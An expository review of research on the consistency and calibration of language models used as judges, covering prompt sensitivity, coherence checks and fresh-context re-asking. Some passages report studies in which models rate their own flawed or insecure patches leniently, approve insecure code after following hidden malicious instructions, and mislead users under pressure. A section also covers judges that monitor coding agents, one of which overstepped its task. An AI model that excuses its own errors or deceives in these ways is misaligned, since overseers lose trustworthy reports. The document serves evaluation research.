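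Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models are steadier on text, which seems to conflict with JudgeSense, but their results are mixed. Qwen3-235B was steadier than Qwen3-30B on all four criteria for summaries but less steady on three of the five criteria for general responses.

They deliberately left out bigger changes, such as reordering the rubric or rewriting whole sentences. In their view, a prompt changed that much is a new measuring instrument, and a developer should test it from scratch. One of their experiments supports this. More detailed instructions lowered GPT-4o's inconsistency in judging the naturalness of conversations from 0.28 to 0.10, and a request for step-by-step reasoning lowered it further to 0.01. The same request raised GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency from 0.21 to 0.47.

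In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) also found that a prompt that helps one judge can harm another. They compared nine prompting methods, including worked examples, assigned roles and instructions translated into the language of the text, using 1.07 million scores from four open judges across 27 languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, and the prompting method explained 1.2%. Another 5.6% came from the interaction between the two, meaning that the same method affected different judges differently.

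Translating the instructions raised the average score from Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered the average from Cohere's Aya Expanse by 0.32. Gemma's scores with the basic prompt had been unusually low, so part of its rise may reflect that low starting point, and native speakers checked only some of the translations. But accuracy also moved in opposite directions. When the models scored machine translations that people had rated, translated instructions gave Gemma its highest correlation with the human ratings (0.455) and Aya its lowest (0.219). Developers who test a prompt on one judge therefore learn little about how it will work on another.

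### Whether verdicts follow the rubric

The view also assumes that the judge applies the rubric it receives. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this with judges that compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers tried to predict the overall verdict *o<sub>i</sub>* from the five criterion scores *f<sub>ij</sub>*:

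$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i.$$

They also fitted a more flexible equation that included squares and products of the scores. If the overall verdict follows from the criteria, the equation should explain nearly all of the verdict's variance. It left 26% unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 71% and 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the setup.

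These figures probably overstate the problem. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question, so a faithful judge could give safety more weight in one comparison and style more weight in another. An equation with fixed weights would count this variation as unexplained variance, but it is hard to account for 90% this way.

Scores on the different criteria were also highly correlated, above 0.93 for most pairs. A judge that separated conciseness from completeness should sometimes find that an answer gains on one and loses on the other, even though better models may do better on everything. When the overall verdict doesn't follow the written criteria, the judge's confidence applies to a standard that the developer never wrote down.

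In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well the rubric's text alone predicts the verdict. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether answers to medical questions met criteria written by clinicians. The researchers trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from the criteria, without showing it the questions or answers. Its balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for always guessing the more common verdict.

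This does not prove that the judge ignored the answers. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so anyone who knew the subject could guess fairly well which ones most answers would fail, just as a teacher can often predict which exam questions students will get wrong.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore changed the answers and kept the criteria the same. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one in 37.7% of pairs, did the reverse in 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Despite a manual check, some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, but a judge this insensitive to the answer could easily produce verdicts that depend mostly on the criterion. They tested only one small judge, so the result may not hold for stronger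 ones.

### Positive and negative wording

A question and its negation make a cleaner test than two paraphrases. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, points out that paraphrases might legitimately mean different things, so different answers to them do not prove a mistake. But if a judge answers YES to "Is the summary correct?" with 80% confidence, it should answer NO to "Is the summary incorrect?" with 80% confidence. JudgeSense leaves out negated questions, so its figures do not measure the effect of negation.

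Bagaria and colleagues ran a similar test, reversing the criteria but keeping the answers the same. They used 1,000 medical conversations, with answers from Gemma and from Meta's Llama. The verdict reversed, as it should, for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. In most of the other cases, the judge failed the answer under both the original criterion and its opposite, which happened for 82.4% of all Gemma's answers and 64.7% of all Llama's.

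This pattern could come from a judge that tends to fail answers whatever the criterion, or from reversed criteria that aren't exact opposites of the originals. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose", so a judge would be right to fail it on both. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, which makes such cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

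*FramingQA* (2026) tested models on answering questions, not on judging. It covers law, medicine, finance and robotics, and presents the same fact in plain and negated forms, sometimes naming the right answer and sometimes a wrong one. The models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact. The benchmark's strictest measure gives credit only if the model gets every version right, which makes small error rates look large. A model with an independent 5% chance of error on each of 20 versions would get all of them right only 36% of the time.

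### The grading scale

Changing a scale from 0–5 to 0–100 does not change the criteria. If a judge's assessment of each answer were fixed and only had to be converted to a number, the change would make no difference beyond rounding. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six judges and 5,497 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All three scales allowed fractions, so none was coarser than another.

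After the researchers converted the scores to a common range, most judges scored consistently across scales on items with fairly objective answers, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing. Scores were much less consistent for the quality of summaries and open-ended answers. The judges chose tokens with some randomness, so part of this inconsistency might have appeared even if the scale had stayed the same.

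Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on every scale. The judges' average scores were closest to the students' on the 0–5 scale and furthest on the 0–10 scale. Precision doesn't easily explain this order, since 0–10 is the middle of the three scales. The order also varied by task, so it is not a reason to use 0–5 everywhere.

The number of categories matters as well as their labels. Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five coherence ratings to two, counting 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low. The average effect of rewording fell from 18.1 points to 7.4, because most of the rating changes had been only one step on the scale. Coherence was still the least steady task, but the effect was only about a third larger than for factuality, compared with three times as large before. The 7.4 figure depends on the choice of cutoff.

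How much these one-point moves affect measured calibration depends on which ratings count as correct. They can make a correct rating incorrect if only an exact match counts, but many make no difference if a rating can be one point off and still count.

### What happens to confidence itself

Most of these experiments recorded verdicts and not confidence, so the direct evidence for this view is thin. The sensitivity score can miss large changes in confidence. Suppose a judge picks verdict *k* with probability *p<sub>k</sub>* under one wording and *q<sub>k</sub>* under another. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability Σ*p<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub>*. Two runs with the same wording agree, on average across the two wordings, with probability ½Σ(*p<sub>k</sub>*² + *q<sub>k</sub>*²). The difference is

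$$\Delta\mathrm{JSS} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

If a judge answers YES in 90% of runs under one wording and 70% under the other, its confidence measured by agreement drops 20 points, but the sensitivity score drops only 4. Nearly all the judges in JudgeSense ran at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most likely token. At that setting, the probability of YES could fall from 95% to 60% without changing any verdict.

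Agreement among Yagubyan's repeated runs is a measure of confidence. It changed by an average of 13.4 percentage points between the two prompts, but random variation in samples of 20 could account for around half of that.

The best evidence on token probabilities is still Kim and Kang's finding that the preceding text can change how answers rank, though their models were answering questions, not judging. *POSIX* (2024), an index of prompt sensitivity, also measures how the probability of the same response changes under different prompts. A similar measure applied to judges would detect changes in confidence that don't change the verdict.

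How well a developer can correct for a new prompt depends on whether it only raises or lowers confidence or also changes the order of the scores. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) simulated simple shifts, such as all judges becoming harsher or avoiding extreme scores. These shifts made a plain average of ten judges up to 40% worse at predicting preferences, while combinations fitted to data were affected much less. But the simulated shifts kept the scores in the same order, and a real change of prompt may not.

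Some evidence suggests that calibration also differs between criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested Jev Choice, a specialised model offered as a cheaper alternative to a language model, on a set of rated chat responses. When it judged how engaging a response was, 83.1% of its verdicts were wrong at an average confidence of 72%, and confidence did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52). On the other criteria in the same dataset, errors fell steeply as confidence rose. A single correction for the whole rubric would make confidence too low on those criteria and leave it far too high on engagement. However, the engagement result rests on only 59 verdicts, and the comparison is between different questions, not different wordings of one question.

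Two other studies come close to the missing experiment, but neither shows how well a correction still works after a developer rewrites the prompt for the same task. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) varied only the rubric, keeping GPT-5-mini as the judge and using the same 200 human-labelled answers, but it compared the judge's verdicts with the human labels and did not measure the judge's confidence. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examined whether a correction fitted on one task works on another, and notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested this.

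### Whether rigid answer matching is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity of models to prompts comes from the way researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of each prompt. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt when they scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. When they instead let the model write its answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare it with the correct one, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

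This is good evidence that rigid scoring can make models look sensitive to prompt wording. However, Hua and colleagues varied only the prompts of the models taking the test, not the judge's prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this doesn't establish how sensitive the judge is. The judges in JudgeSense also choose from a few fixed answers, such as YES and NO, so a program would rarely miss a correct reply because of unexpected wording.

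The judge in Hua and colleagues' study also had an easy task, because it could see the correct answer. JudgeSense found fairly small effects for yes-or-no judgments even when the judge could not see the answer, so the two studies are compatible. For factual checks with clear criteria, a small change of wording probably doesn't change most verdicts. The case for treating each prompt as a separate judge is stronger when the judge rates quality or when a developer has restructured the prompt.

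Even in Hua and colleagues' own data, the average can stay stable while results on individual questions change. When people checked a sample of the answers, 73% of questions were answered correctly under all 12 prompts or incorrectly under all 12. On a set of very difficult science questions, only 52% were. Changes on the remaining questions largely cancel out in a benchmark score, but they matter to a developer who accepts or rejects verdicts one at a time.

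The reply also suggests a problem for developers who take confidence from the probabilities of the tokens PASS and FAIL. The scoring method that made Gemma 2 look so unstable relied on the same kind of number, the probabilities of the answer options. If these probabilities vary with the prompt's layout while the written answer stays the same, a judge's confidence may be unstable even when its verdict is steady.

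## The case for asking the judge again in a fresh context

If every prompt needs its own labels, a developer who often changes prompts will rarely have enough of them. People who favour re-asking reply that some errors show up without labels. If a judge passes the bridge summary in one conversation and fails it in another, with the same article, summary and rubric in both, the developer can know that one of the verdicts is wrong without reading the article. The strongest version of their view is that a developer should re-ask on every new prompt and on live work, including work that no available person could label reliably, and should distrust the verdicts that change.

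### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, introduced this kind of test for models whose answers nobody can check. They built on metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering in which the tester doesn't know the correct output of any single run but does know how the outputs of several runs should be related. The tester chooses inputs *x* that stand in some relation *P*, for which the true answers must stand in a relation *Q*. A model *f* is consistent if

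$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q\bigl(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots\bigr).$$

A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though this check can't show which.

In one experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers then made the suspects' criminal records better or worse. The right decision in each case is debatable, but a worse record should never help a suspect get bail. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. A developer could test a judge in the same way by adding a second false statement to the bridge summary and checking that the probability of PASS does not go up.

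The researchers also asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. In 10.9% of pairs, the sum of the two differed from 100% by more than 20 points. Random variation explains only part of such inconsistencies. When the researchers asked exactly the same question four times, they found that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large inconsistencies they had found with paraphrases.

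A contradiction between the judge's answers reveals an error, but Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no contradiction does not mean there are no errors. Agreement therefore proves much less than disagreement does.

Some evidence suggests that consistent models are also more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters built on eight language models against ten rules of probability. Forecasters that broke the rules less tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, but others gave little information about accuracy.

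However, the same team built a forecaster that adjusted its probabilities to make them consistent with one another, and its forecasts were no more accurate. It became more consistent only on the rules they had tuned it for. Fluri and colleagues had similarly found that telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering reduced the share of large violations on negated questions from 10.9% to 2.9%, but raised it on paraphrases from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who tunes a judge to pass a consistency check can therefore no longer use that check as evidence about the judge.

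### Four ways to ask again

Several methods go under the name of asking again, and a changed verdict means something different in each.

| Method | What the judge receives the second time | What may explain a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | The same prompt | Random variation |
| Neutral reconsideration | The same conversation, with the first verdict in it, and a request to assess the item again | Random variation, the first verdict or the request itself |
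| Fresh-context re-asking | The item, evidence and criteria in a new conversation | Random variation or whatever the tester removed |
| Coherence check | A question whose answer is logically tied to the first | Random variation, the wording or probabilities that do not fit together |

Random variation appears in every row, so the exact repeat is the baseline for the other methods. It can be larger than it looks. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. They ran 200 of these tests five times each with identical prompts, and on average 92.3% of the runs gave the more common result. That sounds steady, but it implies that two runs chosen at random would disagree 12% to 15% of the time. (If four runs out of five agree, four of the ten possible pairs still disagree.)

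A neutral way to ask the judge to reconsider is to send one more message, such as "Please assess the summary again using the same criteria." Asking "Are you sure?" hints at a mistake, so the response partly reflects how easily the judge is persuaded. Even with a neutral request, the first verdict remains in the context, so the second is not independent of it.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared this method with review in a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted 150 errors in them. The same model then looked for the errors under different conditions. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that the model found with the share of its findings that were real errors.

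| Review by the same model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Once, in the conversation that produced the work | 27.1% |
| A second time in that conversation, with the first review visible | 21.7% |
| In a new conversation, with the original request | 23.8% |
| In a new conversation, without the request | 28.6% |

The fresh review without the request was clearly better than a second look in the old conversation (*p* = 0.004), although the two also differed in the language of the review. It was not significantly better than a single review in the old conversation (*p* = 0.26). This suggests that a developer who has the budget for a second opinion from the same model should get it in a new conversation.

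### Probabilities that have to fit together

A coherence check asks different questions about the same item and compares the probabilities. If *C* is the statement that the bridge summary is correct, then

$$\Pr(C) + \Pr(\text{not } C) = 1.$$

A judge that gives a summary a 70% chance of being correct and a 60% chance of being incorrect would be sure to lose money if it bet on both at those odds. It would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the summary is correct and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it isn't. Only one ticket could win, so it would spend $1.30 to get back $1.

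A rubric with two criteria, *A* and *B*, gives another check:

$$\max\bigl(\Pr(A) + \Pr(B) - 1,\; 0\bigr) \le \Pr(A \text{ and } B) \le \min\bigl(\Pr(A), \Pr(B)\bigr).$$

A summary can't be more likely to meet two criteria than to meet either one of them. If a judge gives an 80% chance that a summary is accurate and a 70% chance that it is complete, the chance that it is both must be between 50% and 70%. If the judge answers 75%, it has made a mistake, whatever the summary contains.

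Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecaster. If *p* is the probability of a statement and *n* the probability of its negation, the violation is

$$V(p, n) = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-n)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,n}\right).$$

The inconsistency score is zero when the judge's probabilities for "correct" (*p*) and "incorrect" (*n*) add up to 100%. It is 0.010 for probabilities of 50% and 60%, and 0.057 for 89% and 1%, although both pairs miss 100% by ten points. The second pair scores worse because a judge that is 89% sure of "correct" should give "incorrect" 11%, and 1% is only an eleventh of that.

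Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran these checks on 160 items. Some were pairs of sentences, to be judged on whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Others were medical research questions that the evidence might answer with yes, no or maybe. For each of the three possible labels, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of probabilities. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a specialised model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text.

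| Source of the probability | Average distance from adding up to 1 | "No" to both questions | "Yes" to both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 pair | 31 pairs |
| Qwen, stated in words | 0.122 | 10 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Qwen, token probability | 0.293 | 196 pairs | 4 pairs |

Random variation alone would have produced a distance of only 0.013 for Jev and about 0.006 for Qwen's token probabilities. The two Qwen rows use the same model and questions but err in opposite directions. Li and colleagues conclude that part of the incoherence comes from how they extracted the probability and not from the model's underlying judgment. Wording may explain another part. Jev's probabilities for two descriptions of the same event ("not X" and "either Y or Z") differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its total for negation.

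The same experiment revealed a calibration error without using the correct answers. Exactly one of the three labels applied to each item, so the statements that a label applied had to be true a third of the time. Jev gave them an average probability of 0.380 instead of 0.333. The same check doesn't work for PASS verdicts on summaries, because logic doesn't determine how many summaries deserve a PASS. A judge could give "correct" and "incorrect" probabilities that always sum to 1 and still be overconfident in both its passes and its fails.

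A coherence check also can't show the developer which way of asking to prefer. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) asked Jev and Laya, an open model with about 421 million parameters, to sort short texts into specific categories, both directly and in stages, by choosing a broad category first and then a specific one inside it. The probability of a broad category should equal the sum of the probabilities of the specific categories inside it, but neither model came close. On one set of customer requests with 150 categories, the staged method lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Only labels could show which method was better for each model. A developer who asks a judge about each criterion separately and also for an overall verdict faces the same problem when the two conflict.

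Judges that choose between two answers without giving probabilities can still contradict themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes two checks. The first tests whether the judge favours the same answer after the tester swaps the order of the two. The second tests whether the judge's preferences fit into a ranking, which they don't if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This check counts the fewest preferences that would have to change to make a ranking possible, which is one in this example.

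### How to re-ask

Fresh-context re-asking tests whether the surrounding conversation has influenced a verdict. The tester changes the context and tries to keep everything else the same:

1. Freeze the item. The second judgment must be of exactly the same text, because a model that writes the summary again may write a better or worse one.
2. Decide what to remove and what to keep. Earlier turns, stated stakes, claims about who wrote the item and the first verdict with its confidence should go. The article, the criteria and the scale should stay.
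3. Ask for a verdict both ways, with the same model and settings.
4. Repeat each of the two prompts without changing it.
5. Subtract the repeat flip rate, averaged over the two prompts, from the flip rate between them.
6. Count how many verdicts became stricter and how many more lenient.

The second step is the hardest because earlier turns can contain evidence. If a user wrote earlier that the newspaper had corrected the vote to 11 to 0, that message is evidence about whether the summary is right. Removing it would change the question, and changing the verdict from PASS to FAIL would then be correct. The tester should copy such messages into the new conversation.

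In Song's experiment, the best fresh review differed from the review in the old conversation in two ways, because the reviewer saw neither the conversation nor the original request. Song (2026) points out this problem in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a later analysis of the same data. The fresh review scored 23.8% with the request and 28.6% without it, but this difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.057). When Song had other models review the same work, withholding the request raised the score by 2 to 3 percentage points for two of them and made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. The request may therefore matter as much as the conversation, so a tester measuring the effect of the conversation needs to keep the request in both versions.

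The same study also shows why the fourth step is necessary. In the first run, the fresh review scored 37.2% and the review in the old conversation scored 25.7%. Based on that run, the original version of *Cross-Context Review* reported a significant advantage for the fresh review. In the second run, the fresh review scored 25.0% and the old-conversation review scored higher, at 28.6%. Song later excluded the third run of the old-conversation review because its records might not be genuine model output, and withdrew the claim. With that run included, the difference would have been significant.

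### An example with 200 verdicts

In an invented example of the last two steps, a judge assesses 200 summaries at the end of the conversations in which it wrote them, then again in new conversations. The two verdicts differ on 36 summaries. The judge gives 30 of these a PASS in the original conversation and a FAIL in the new one, and does the reverse for the other six. When the tester reruns the same prompts, an average of 12 verdicts change.

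The flip rate between the two contexts is 36/200 (18%) and the repeat flip rate is 12/200 (6%), so the context accounts for about 12 percentage points. With only 200 items, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 18 points.

Like the sensitivity score in JudgeSense, the corrected flip rate depends on the square of the change in the judge's probabilities, so small shifts barely affect it. If the context raised the chance of a PASS by ten percentage points on every summary, the corrected flip rate would be only one percentage point.

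The direction of the flips can reveal shifts that the subtraction misses. Random variation should produce about as many lenient flips as strict ones. If the context had no influence on direction, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would happen about 7 times in 100,000. The original conversations also produced 24 more passes out of 200 (30 − 6), which made their pass rate 12 percentage points higher. One simple explanation that fits these numbers is that the conversation turned 24 fails into passes and the other 12 flips were random, six in each direction.

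Other splits would have led to different conclusions. With 18 flips each way, the judge would be just as unstable, but the pass rate would not have changed, so a developer who needed only the average could ignore the instability. With 12 flips in total, all lenient, the subtraction would give zero and suggest that the context made no difference. But if that were true, the chance of all 12 going the same way would be about one in 2,000.

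This doesn't show that the fresh verdicts are right. The judge might have been too lenient about its own work in the original conversation, or too strict in the fresh one because it no longer had some useful information. But the developer now has a list of 36 summaries on which at least one verdict must be wrong, and a person can check those first. Producing the list takes 800 calls to the judge, four for each summary.

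### Models that judge their own work

The best evidence that conversations influence verdicts comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Developers often ask a coding assistant to review a change it has just written, before a person or a program decides whether to accept it. The researchers wanted to know whether the assistant judges its work more leniently in that conversation than it would judge the same work elsewhere.

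In their main experiment, models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. The models then rated the patches for correctness on a ten-point scale in three settings:

- In the same turn, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response.
- In the previous-turn setting, the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating.
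- In a fresh context, the patch appeared in a user's message as a proposed solution, with no sign that the model had written it.

The researchers used the test results as reference labels to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the previous-turn setting. Given one working and one broken patch at random, the judge would rank them wrongly about one time in 100 in a fresh context and 11 times in 100 when it rated its own patch in the same response. Ratings rose mainly for broken patches. If they had risen equally for all patches, a developer could have compensated by raising the threshold for acceptance, but changing the threshold doesn't correct the order in which the judge ranks patches.

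It is unclear whether the same model did all the rating. In one passage, Khullar and colleagues give 0.99 as the fresh-context result for models rating their own patches. In another, they give 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 rating patches by GPT-5, and 0.89 and 0.92 for GPT-5 rating its own. Both passages could be correct, but if the fresh-context figure comes from a different judge, some of the gap may reflect a difference between the models rather than the settings.

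The rest of the study doesn't depend on that comparison. The researchers also had models rate one another's patches and compared each model's ratings with its own fresh-context ratings. Ratings rose most when the model had written the patch itself. When another model had written it, the increase was much smaller and often disappeared, even though the patch still appeared as the judge's own earlier message. If the fresh-context prompt simply made models stricter, the increase should have been about the same regardless of which model wrote the patch.

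Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. The researchers gave models insecure patches in a fresh context and told them that they had written the patches, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. The average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. A developer therefore can't test for this bias by adding "you wrote this" to a prompt. The test needs patches that the judge wrote, in the context where it wrote them. A test on a fixed set of other people's patches could make the judge look much better than it will be in use.

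The effect was sometimes large enough to change decisions. In one setting, models that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the code and written insecure patches were five times as likely to approve those patches in the self-review format. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common, so random variation alone doesn't explain the effect. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce it.

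Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple, and they did not test long multi-turn conversations. The effect also did not appear for every model in every setting. But the remedy is easy for a developer to apply, because copying the patch into a new conversation takes little more work than asking for the review in the old one.

### Re-scoring answers given under pressure

Asking again in a fresh context can also show that a judgment doesn't depend on the original conversation. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Confidently Deceptive* to study answers in which models misled the user. A model that has just given a misleading answer may report that the answer is probably false. But it may report this only because of the conversation, for example because it is still following an instruction to say something untrue.

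The researchers therefore gave each finished answer back to the same model in a new conversation, together with the original question. They left out the instruction that had produced the answer and the confidence reports that came with it. The model rated how likely the answer was to be factually correct by choosing one of ten categories, and the researchers converted that category into a number between 0 and 1.

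The most useful results come from answers that were misleading without any instruction to lie. Two sets of scenarios put Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Zhipu's GLM-4.7-Flash under pressure, for instance through conflicting incentives. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read the question, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer, and flagged attempts to mislead. In the new conversation, average belief in the flagged answers ranged from 0.16 to 0.56, depending on the model and scenario set, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the other answers. The averages are well apart, but where the flagged average was near 0.56, many individual answers could still overlap with the unflagged ones.

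When the researchers had explicitly asked for a false answer, the models still rated it as unlikely to be true in a new conversation without that instruction, though the instruction had lowered their reported belief somewhat. For two models, the average belief in misleading answers on one set of ethical dilemmas was about 0.05 in the new conversation, almost the same as in the original. On the other two sets it usually rose, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27.

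Asad and colleagues point out that the answer stays visible in the new conversation. The procedure removes the instruction and the earlier reports, but not evidence in the answer, such as an obvious factual error. The result shows that the models could recognise many of these answers as false when they read them, but not that they had recognised this while writing them. The method can also fail, since some models that developers had trained to give false answers rated those answers as true.

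The choice of question matters as well as the context. The researchers had the models report, along with each answer, how likely it was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. When the instructions to Qwen on the ethical dilemmas also demanded maximum certainty, the average firmness it reported for its misleading answers rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while the average likelihood of truth it reported stayed below 0.1. A developer who asks a judge only how firmly it stands by a verdict could get a confident reply about a verdict the judge would rate as probably wrong.

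### Adding context instead of removing it

A developer may want to test a verdict that the judge gave with little context. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) propose cross-contextual consistency (C3), which puts irrelevant sentences before a question and measures whether the answers change. For example, they placed "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before an arithmetic problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace.

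They ran each question 30 times as it stood and 30 times with added sentences, and compared the two sets of answers:

$$\mathrm{C3} = 1 - D\bigl(\text{answers to the original},\ \text{answers with added context}\bigr).$$

*D* is a distance scaled from 0 to 1, so a C3 of 1 means that the added sentences did not change the spread of answers. In a different context, the model may stop giving a wrong answer that it would repeat every time under a single prompt.

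On all six benchmarks, averaged over 16 models, C3 separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among repeated runs did. Its AUROC was 0.917 on simple arithmetic problems, against 0.861 for agreement, but only 0.597 against 0.577 on high-school statistics. C3 also did better than the models' stated confidence, which was close to chance on every benchmark.

The improvement over plain repetition was modest, between 0.015 and 0.079, and the method needs 60 runs per question, or 12,000 for the 200 summaries in the example. Wu and colleagues tested models on answering questions, not on judging answers. A judge works from an article and a rubric, which may make its verdicts more stable than answers to a question alone, so C3 might find fewer of its errors.

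## The case that only outside labels can show calibration

Sceptics argue that nothing computed from a judge's own outputs can establish its calibration, because those outputs don't show how often its verdicts are right. Asking the judge again can reveal that its verdicts are unstable, but a judge can also give the same wrong verdict in every context.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* contains a short proof of this point. Suppose a developer has labels for one task and uses the judge on a second task without labels. On the new task, answers that receive a certain score might be correct 25% or 75% of the time. The developer sees the same inputs and scores in either case, so any correction must return the same probability in both. If it returns 50%, it is wrong by 25 percentage points either way, and any other number is further off in one of the two cases. Rewording the prompt or opening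 a new conversation wouldn't help if the judge's replies were also the same in both cases.

Unlabelled data can still be useful, although the proof rules out using it to guarantee calibration. In the negation test on Jev, for example, logic alone revealed a calibration error. A developer with good reason to think that a new task is like an old one could also reuse the old task's labels. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) points out a related gap in the common practice of scoring models with a judge and no reference scores. This practice accounts for random variation in the sample but not for uncertainty about how good the judge is.

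### Apollo Research's test of 16 judges

In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested 16 models as judges that monitor coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. The judges scored 2,904 coding sessions for severity, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). The sessions came from real work, but a language model had inserted a failure into each one. The failures were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions and broader security problems. Each judge saw the whole session and a rubric for one kind of failure, but was not told what had been inserted or where.

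The judges did not say how confident they were, so the study did not measure calibration of confidence. It measured how well their scores matched reference scores, in two ways. Spearman correlation compares the order of the sessions, and mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score *s* and the reference score *r*:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_i - r_i|.$$

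A judge that scored every session three points too low, on a scale where 10 is worst, would have a rank correlation of 1 and a mean absolute error of 3. It would still work for a developer who reviews the 50 worst sessions each week. But if the developer reviewed only sessions scoring above 8, they would never review any, because the judge would give even the worst sessions a 7.

Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the sessions best, with a correlation of 0.90, and GPT-5.5 had the smallest mean absolute error, at 0.90 points. Claude models tended to score low, often because they discounted violations in local or internal work. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score high. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted violations least, but their average scores were no higher than the reference. Apollo Research describes two sessions on which the judges disagreed. In one, an agent that was asked only to fix a bug and write tests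 also ran a full production pipeline. In the other, an agent saved a website token that is meant to be public.

| Source of the score | Production pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

A developer could compensate for Opus 4.8's mild scores by lowering the threshold for review to 5. No threshold would separate these two sessions for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, because each model gave both sessions the same score. Accuracy also depended on the kind of failure. For a single judge, the rank correlation varied by up to about 0.15 between kinds, and the mean absolute error by up to about 0.9 points. Extended reasoning raised the correlation by 0.06 to 0.09 for small models but hardly changed it for the strongest ones.

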